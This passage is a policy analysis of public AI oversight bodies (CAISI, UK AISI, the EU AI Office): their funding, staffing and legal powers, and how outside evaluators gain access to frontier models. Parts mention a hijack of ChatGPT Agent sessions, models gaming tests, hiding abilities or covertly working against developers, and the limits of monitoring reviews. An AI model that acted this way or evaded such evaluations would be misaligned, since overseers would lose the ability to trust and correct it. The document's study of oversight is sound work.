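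Disclosure does less to curb industry influence than its supporters hope. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another pointed to the Lobbying Disclosure Act as a strict law that works. Nobody could compile the spending figures above without it. But campaign groups can avoid much of the scrutiny. A nonprofit such as Build American AI can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI, and as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised. It never has to name its donors. Disclosure mostly gives journalists and opponents information, so its value depends on whether anyone uses it.

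Expertise inside government addresses the problem that Hall and Deardorff described, because legislators with capable staff need less free help from lobbyists. Wei and colleagues call building this capacity urgent. The evidence that it helps is mostly indirect, since nobody has compared AI laws from well-staffed and badly staffed committees. The findings of Tran and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because agencies already receive plenty of research from universities and civil society groups and mainly need staff who can read it.

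Companies have sometimes helped to fund technical posts in government, and one interviewee told Wei that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the experts spot unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's outlook. Paying them from public funds removes at least one reason to suspect that they share the industry's outlook.

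## Money, staff and authority for the public bodies in charge

Whether a government has enough technical staff depends on what it has asked them to do. An office of 140 people would be far larger than needed to keep a register but much too small to test every new AI model, so an analyst has to estimate the work before judging the headcount. The estimate will be rough, but it is usually good enough to distinguish a body that is slightly short-staffed from one that cannot do its job at all.

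### Sizing a body for its task

The analyst lists the body's duties, estimates how many people each would occupy, multiplies by what a person costs, and compares the total with what the body has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, did this for CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It sorted the work that the Trump administration had assigned to the centre into four groups and estimated the annual cost of each:

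- Bringing frontier AI expertise into government: $3.5 million
- Developing evaluations and standards: $24.6 million
- Monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations: $13.7 million
- Sharing findings, working on international standards and dealing with industry: $10.2 million

These add up to $52 million. Managers, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million a year. A limited version of the centre that ran basic evaluations and left many secondary tasks undone would need $26 million.

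Such a calculation depends heavily on the assumed cost of one employee. The think tank multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover the agency's other running costs, which gives about $350,000. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, uses lower figures. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) assumed three employees at $250,000 each to adapt a national database of software flaws to AI and design a voluntary incident reporting process. For a bill on voluntary AI guidelines, CBO (2024) assumed one person at $270,000.

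When a duty has a measurable workload, an analyst can calculate how many staff it needs. For example, suppose developers file 200 incident reports a year with the new under secretary's office in the FRONTIER Act, and each report takes five working days to review. That is 1,000 days of work, or about five people at 220 working days each. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Duty | Staff (illustrative) |
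|---|---|
| Write and update three sets of regulations | 12 |
| Build and run two confidential reporting systems | 6 |
| License and supervise verification organisations | 8 |
| Review incident reports | 5 |
| Keep the public register and settle disputes over redactions | 3 |
| Assess models and advise on emergency orders | 8 |
| Management and support, at one person for every seven others | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

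At CBO's figure of $250,000 each, these 48 people would cost $12 million a year. At $350,000 each they would cost $16.8 million, or about $22 million with the think tank's further allowances of 10 per cent for overhead and then 18 per cent for contractors and computing. The bill authorises no money for the office. On these assumptions, CAISI's entire $10 million appropriation would pay for 22 to 40 people. Even if Commerce transferred the whole centre, the office would be short of staff and nobody would be left to do the centre's present work.

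Halving every staff number would still leave a cost of $6 million to $11 million, so the main finding does not depend on those guesses. An annual average also hides the worst period, the first 180 days, when five of the under secretary's tasks are due but much of the staff would not have arrived yet.

### Permission to spend and money to spend

In the US Congress, an authorising law permits a programme and often caps its funding, but a separate appropriation provides the money. For example, a 2024 bill would have authorised $10 million for an AI centre at NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) records that the bill would have no effect on direct spending, because passing it would not by itself have released any money.

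CAISI, by contrast, gets money every year although no statute establishes it. It received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. It got the 2024 money even though Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent that year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The 2026 sum was a maximum, since the statement accompanying the appropriation, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, says "up to $10,000,000". CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is why some accounts give its budget as $15 million. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended in September.

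In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

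Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different reason. A House procedural rule bars a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which for CAISI was $20 million. Transformer's sources say this stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call describes Obernolte offering one at the session. The two reasons may both be true. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill", which would fit a concern about breaking the rule.

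Even if the bill passes, Congress could keep appropriating $10 million. An analyst should separate the estimate of need ($84 million, or closer to $100 million in Obernolte's view) from the amounts authorised and appropriated, and credit Congress only with the amount appropriated. A president's budget request is also a separate figure. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $27 million, more than the House bill would authorise and about what the think tank's limited version would cost.

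NIST's leaders share responsibility with Congress for the shortage. According to the Institute for Progress, they have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories. They could have doubled CAISI's appropriation with less than 2 per cent of that flexible money, though some other laboratory would have had to give it up.

### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

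| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus half of a $10 million loan | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total | More than three times CAISI's total | More than 40 in the AI safety unit, mostly technical; 71 in the two enforcement units |
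| Legal powers over developers | None; it tests by agreement | None; it tests by agreement | Can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale; the Commission can impose fines |
| Right to publish | No legal protection; officials halted its reports in June 2026 | None of its own; it publishes as part of a ministry | None of its own; it publishes as part of the Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
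| Who can overrule it | The head of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and the White House | Ministers | The Commission, and the EU courts |

The staff comparison between CAISI and UK AISI is Transformer's, and it covers everyone they employ, including people in non-technical jobs.

Press accounts disagree about how far Britain outspends the United States. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The official figures explain most of the difference between these ratios. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that UK AISI's £240 million comes from the government's 2025 plan for departmental budgets. The money is part of a £2 billion AI settlement, which Highways Magazine says covers the four years from 2026–27. UK AISI's share averages £60 million a year,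 or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is eight times CAISI's appropriation but little more than five times the appropriation and loan together. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British institute's annual budget as £66 million, which raises the second ratio to almost six.

The gap is about to widen. In October, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million for UK AISI, and the trade association techUK lists the money among the Budget measures. If the government spreads it over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year. TechUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for the increase, and OpenAI has likewise called for a stronger CAISI. Such industry support is useful to a testing institute, but it is weak evidence that companies would support a well-funded regulator, because neither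 institute can block a product.

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but it is short of staff. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two units most important for enforcement had 71 people together when the powers took effect on 2 August, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports these units.

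*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. That would be decent progress, but one of the units also handles AI regulation more generally. The office's duties are growing too, and it now supervises AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms.

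Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's earlier law on online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect from the AI Office. Within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph notes that none of these cases produced a fine in the first year, although the Commission had a larger and more experienced team working on them. If the Commission has fined no AI company by August 2027, that alone will not show that the AI Office is too weak. A complete absence of formal requests and investigations would be more worrying.

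### What more money would not have fixed at CAISI

Most of CAISI's difficulties in 2026 had little to do with its budget. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. A replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was running it as well.

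Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. In May, they had it take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times. The section on AI threats in a White House national security memo named security officials but not CAISI. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed in November.

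That same June, the government made its most forceful decisions yet about individual AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company took them offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Countries set up testing centres to inform decisions like these. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, seems to have tested the Anthropic model days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

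But Transformer reports that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. No law obliged any of them to ask CAISI for its findings or explain why they disagreed. With $100 million, the centre could have tested the models more thoroughly, but they could still have ignored the results.

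UK AISI has no power over developers either, but it appears to have more influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. This suggests greater influence, but the companies choose what to include, and the difference may partly reflect what each institute allowed them to publish.

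In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

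The second view deserves more attention than it gets. Leung's double role suggests that closeness to a head of government can help a testing body, and CAISI's distance from the White House in June clearly did not help it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But CAISI, unlike UK AISI, no longer makes its findings public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is listening to its testers or pressuring them. A fiscal 2028 budget request well above $27 million and a return to publishing assessments would support the optimistic reading.

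### Federal agencies and earlier AI mandates

The best evidence on what happens when a government gives agencies AI duties without enough means to fulfill them comes from the United States. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined three binding measures: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided these into 45 requirements and searched public records in October and November 2022 for proof that each had been carried out.

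The researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent. About 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. The researchers also checked up to 220 agencies for the inventories of AI uses that the 2020 order required. Roughly half had published none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

Because the team relied on public documents, it may have missed work that agencies did without announcing it. This matters less for the plans and inventories, which agencies were required to publish. Lawrence and colleagues blame the failure on a lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders, and on vague instructions that left agencies unsure whether the rules applied to them. Money could buy expertise and staff, but the lack of committed leaders is closer to a problem of political will, and the vague instructions to one of shared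 understanding. The study cannot show how much each contributed, which is a larger uncertainty than the gaps in the public record.

Bolton, Potter and Thrower studied 22,000 regulations reviewed by a White House office. They found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads all made it harder for presidents to advance their own priority rules. An administration that leaves CAISI without a permanent director may therefore be weakening a body it wants to use.

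Later results were better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set 13 management and hiring requirements with deadlines up to March 2024, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies had fully met all of them, according to Longterm Wiki's *GAO*. But many of these tasks went to a few central offices, which had to set up councils, draw up recruitment plans and issue guidance, and that is easier than getting 200 agencies to make an inventory. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found more mixed results across agencies in appointing chief AI officers and issuing compliance plans. Werner (2025), in *U.S. Federal AI Governance Sees Progress but Faces Key Challenges, Report Finds*, describes significant progress but persistent problems in leadership, compliance and resources.

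Agencies' AI duties have also grown. GAO counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025. Each may be reasonable, but agencies have to meet them all with the same few specialists.

### New York's hiring law and the limits of looking

Local Law 144, New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, offers a rare chance to compare what companies did with what the regulator noticed. The first evidence, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), was collected within months of the law taking effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the published bias audit and the notice to applicants that the law requires. They spent up to half an hour on each search. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers.

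They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The researchers show that nobody can know whether the 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law, it may not use such a tool, or its lawyers may have concluded that its tool is not covered. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this public inability to tell who has complied "null compliance".

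The city could not easily resolve it either. According to the researchers, the law gave the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate on its own, so enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. The researchers knew of no complaints at the time.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, up to $547,500 a year by the researchers' estimate. A published audit with bad results could expose a company to a discrimination case that costs more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination against a group. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to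 publish it.

The state Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found a different kind of failure. The Comptroller's team identified 17 possible breaches at the same companies where the city had found one. Employers' discretion over scope cannot explain this gap, since it hampered both reviews. According to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting breaches where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) also reports incomplete records and little enforcement on the department's own initiative.

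A city department could afford to look at several hundred websites. The Cornell students made about 620 searches of at most half an hour each, which is no more than 310 hours, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person, not counting the researchers' own checks. The department seems to have lacked the skill to recognise a breach and the authority to question employers who published nothing. A larger budget would fix only the lack of skill.

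*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department agreed to most of them. With the extra money and staff it has received since, the department will probably handle complaints better and review audits more carefully. But employers will still decide whether the law covers them unless the city changes the definition or makes those that claim to be exempt explain why. If someone repeats the Cornell exercise in 2027, most of the websites will probably still have no audit posted.

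### Competing with industry for staff

Public bodies also struggle to hire the people their budgets allow for. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020, 24 per cent into universities and less than 2 per cent into government. Kratsios told the House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

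The US government has several ways around its ordinary pay scale. NIST can use special senior posts that pay above the $195,200 limit, and it can hire staff with critical expertise outside the normal process. That hiring authority was due to expire in 2027, and the 2024 bill on an AI centre proposed extending it to 2029. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. A Senate bill from February 2026 would widen the power to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

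Kratsios favours "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. The Institute for Progress offers some support for this, arguing that CAISI could do most of its engineering early because a good set of tests can last many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, since models outgrow tests so quickly. Short tours also mean that people leave just as they have learned how the government works, and some will return to companies whose models they have tested.

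Public bodies can attract researchers with more than pay. With its $10 million, CAISI still gathered what Transformer describes as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. People who accept a lower salary for influence and the chance to publish have less reason to stay when they lose both. The Associated Press reports that people have left the centre.

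The removal of Burns will make recruitment even harder. Much of the relevant experience is in a few companies, so a government that wants a director who understands frontier models will often have to hire from one of them. Selling shares in a former employer, as ethics rules can require, does not protect a recruit from a White House that has fallen out with the company.

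## Getting evaluators access to frontier systems

Even a testing body with good staff can examine only what developers let it see. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might commit sabotage. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review. A bigger budget would not have changed this, because an evaluator without independent access can judge whether a developer's argument is consistent but must rely on the developer for the facts.

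In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued for giving auditors more access. Auditors of leading systems had relied mainly on "black-box" access, which let them query a system and read its outputs. "White-box" access covers the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company trained, tested and deployed it. Casper and colleagues concluded that both allow much closer scrutiny, and that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

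*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. It also works with any model design, and auditors can repeat a query as often as they like.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

Dividing these kinds of access more finely gives six levels.

| Access | What it adds | A claim it helps to check |
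|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Questions and attacks that any user could try | "The product refuses to help build a weapon" |
| Model without safeguards | Answers that the product would normally refuse to give | "Someone who got past the safeguards would gain little" |
| Reasoning traces | The working that a model writes before it answers | "The model did not behave well only because it recognised a test" |
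| Fine-tuning | Further training on the evaluator's own examples | "The model is not hiding a dangerous ability" |
| Weights and internals | The numbers that make up the model, and its activity as it runs | "The safeguards resist the strongest known attacks" |
| Internal documents and staff | Training records, incident reports, decision logs and interviews | "The company follows its own safety framework" |

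None of these checks is conclusive. For example, models do not always write down what led them to an answer, so a reasoning trace with no sign of wrongdoing is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. The levels of access also form only a rough ranking. An evaluator who has the weights but no documents cannot tell whether managers ignored an incident report, and reading every memo would not show what the model will do when someone attacks it.

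A skilled outside team can learn a lot about a system if it knows something about the design. In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the team understand the system's architecture, and the team then found two new security flaws. At first it thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and took control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. This is strong evidence about one product, but it could not show whether OpenAI was following its safety framework.

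*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) links an auditor's level of access to how confident the auditor can be. It applies to AI developers the distinction accountants make between limited assurance ("we found no sign that this is wrong") and reasonable assurance ("in our opinion this is right"). An auditor with less than a minimum amount of access can offer only limited assurance. An auditor who cannot see how a policy works in practice can confirm what the company intended but not whether the policy is effective. Technical material such as model weights carries the highest security risk, but an auditor who cannot see it can give no assurance about the model itself.

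*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels, from time-limited audits of one system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels will probably require access to weights and internal activity, or permission to fine-tune the model. Auditors would also need company records, such as records of computing use and meeting notes. A legislator who wants reasonable assurance should therefore check that the bill grants this access, because "independent testing" could mean anything from a week with the public chatbot to working inside the developer's office.

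### What fits in 30 days

Evaluators also need time, computing power and somewhere secure to work. The US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain new models before release. Whether that is long enough depends on what the evaluators want to find out.

Suppose evaluators have 300 test tasks. They run each task five times in each of four configurations (with and without safeguards, using each of two sets of tools), because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. The total is 300 × 5 × 4 = 6,000 runs. If a run takes four hours on average and the developer allows 100 at once, the runs take 240 hours, or ten days. With only 20 at once, they take 50 days, and the evaluators' access ends before they finish.

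| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Set up secure accounts and confirm which version of the model the developer has supplied |
| 5–14 | Run the 6,000 tests, and start reading results |
| 15–19 | Correct tests that failed for technical reasons and rerun up to half of the set |
| 20–23 | Attack the safeguards by hand |
| 24–27 | Write the report |
| 28–30 | Let the developer check for errors and secrets, and settle disputes |

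If the evaluators read one transcript in 20 at half an hour each, that is 150 hours of work, or about three days for all six people. The schedule is tight but feasible if the tests already exist. It leaves no room for any serious study of the training records, or for a trial to find out whether the model helps novices do something dangerous, since recruiting volunteers alone could take weeks. If the developer changes the model on day 20, most of the results will describe a version that won't be released.

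Giving evaluators earlier access would help more than having them work faster. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Evaluators can use an early version to fix problems in their tests, then spend the testing window on the version that the public will get.

Working on secure premises slows evaluators further. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Classified tests add another delay because anyone who sees the results needs a security clearance, which commonly takes months in the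 United States. A government therefore has to clear its evaluators long before the 30 days begin.

### Legal protection for testers and their sources

Evaluators without a contract with the developer run legal risks. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so testers who try may lose their accounts. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But companies can still sue, and the policy concerns security flaws, so a researcher testing whether a chatbot deceives its users cannot be sure of protection.

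A contract removes most of that risk but can restrict what the evaluator publishes. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz does not say whether the dismissals were fair, but thinks they may make other staff more cautious. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority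 or a responsible colleague. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law does little to protect an engineer who answers METR's questions frankly.

### Four routes to access and who can refuse

| Route | Who can refuse | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | No legal penalty, though perhaps bad publicity |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer | No penalty under the order, though the government has other ways to press a company |
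| EU AI Act | No provider that the Act covers, unless a court agrees with it | A fine, and possibly limits on sale |
| Licensed private evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | The developer can reject one evaluator but must hire another | Federal or state attorneys general can sue |

Most access so far has been voluntary. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas including deception, hacking and laboratory planning. The six companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes. A company can keep that promise while granting only very narrow access, because it negotiates the details with each evaluator.

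The June order is also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order explicitly says it is not meant to create mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified assessment of their "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. So a model unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might fall outside it. Developers can also share a covered model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure, so that the operators can repair their systems.

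Law firms differ on how to count the 30 days. Crowell & Moring counts them back from public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* counts them back from when the company shares the model with trusted partners, which would lengthen the delay before public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review period. That advice is sensible even though developers can refuse access, because a company that did so might reasonably fear treatment similar to that month's export controls on two Anthropic models.

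The EU AI Office is the only one of these evaluators that can already demand access by law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when those documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can also fine a provider for refusing access.

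These powers have limits. The Act sets no waiting period before release, so an evaluation may begin after millions of people have started using the model. Its research exemption may put internal models outside the Commission's powers. A provider can also challenge a decision in court, which would take far longer than 30 days.

The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to give continuing access to a licensed verifier that the developer chooses. A verifier that felt obstructed could resign or report the obstruction, but it would lose a client by doing so.

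### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently become easier.

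Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld text.

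The most awkward exclusion is model architecture, because an evaluator may need to know whether a design lets a model do much of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share the details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

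METR's terms are exceptional even at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report, has these terms.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
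- The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

OpenAI's announcement followed on 16 November. It says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model versions, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage). The four assessors have separate tasks, which Mowshowitz sets out from the parties' own statements:

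- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on agreement about its scope.
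- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience, but it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

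A stricter rule applies to information from employees, which Apollo cannot publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring corroboration is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But independent corroboration usually requires a record, and OpenAI decides which records Apollo can see. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

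These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

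OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms improve on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Mowshowitz identifies a more serious gap, which is that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this requires broad access to documents and staff, and OpenAI has limited that access.

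### What METR saw at Anthropic and what the public saw

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is the best available evidence of what deep access can reveal. It came from a separate project, run from 12 August to 29 October, to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That project had looser limits on redaction than the October arrangement.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to supply relevant data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's description of the material at length.

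METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models made a real difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's published document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate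 was higher because it included newer models.

Access to internal records also made METR confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that figure was. Talking to staff was less useful. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

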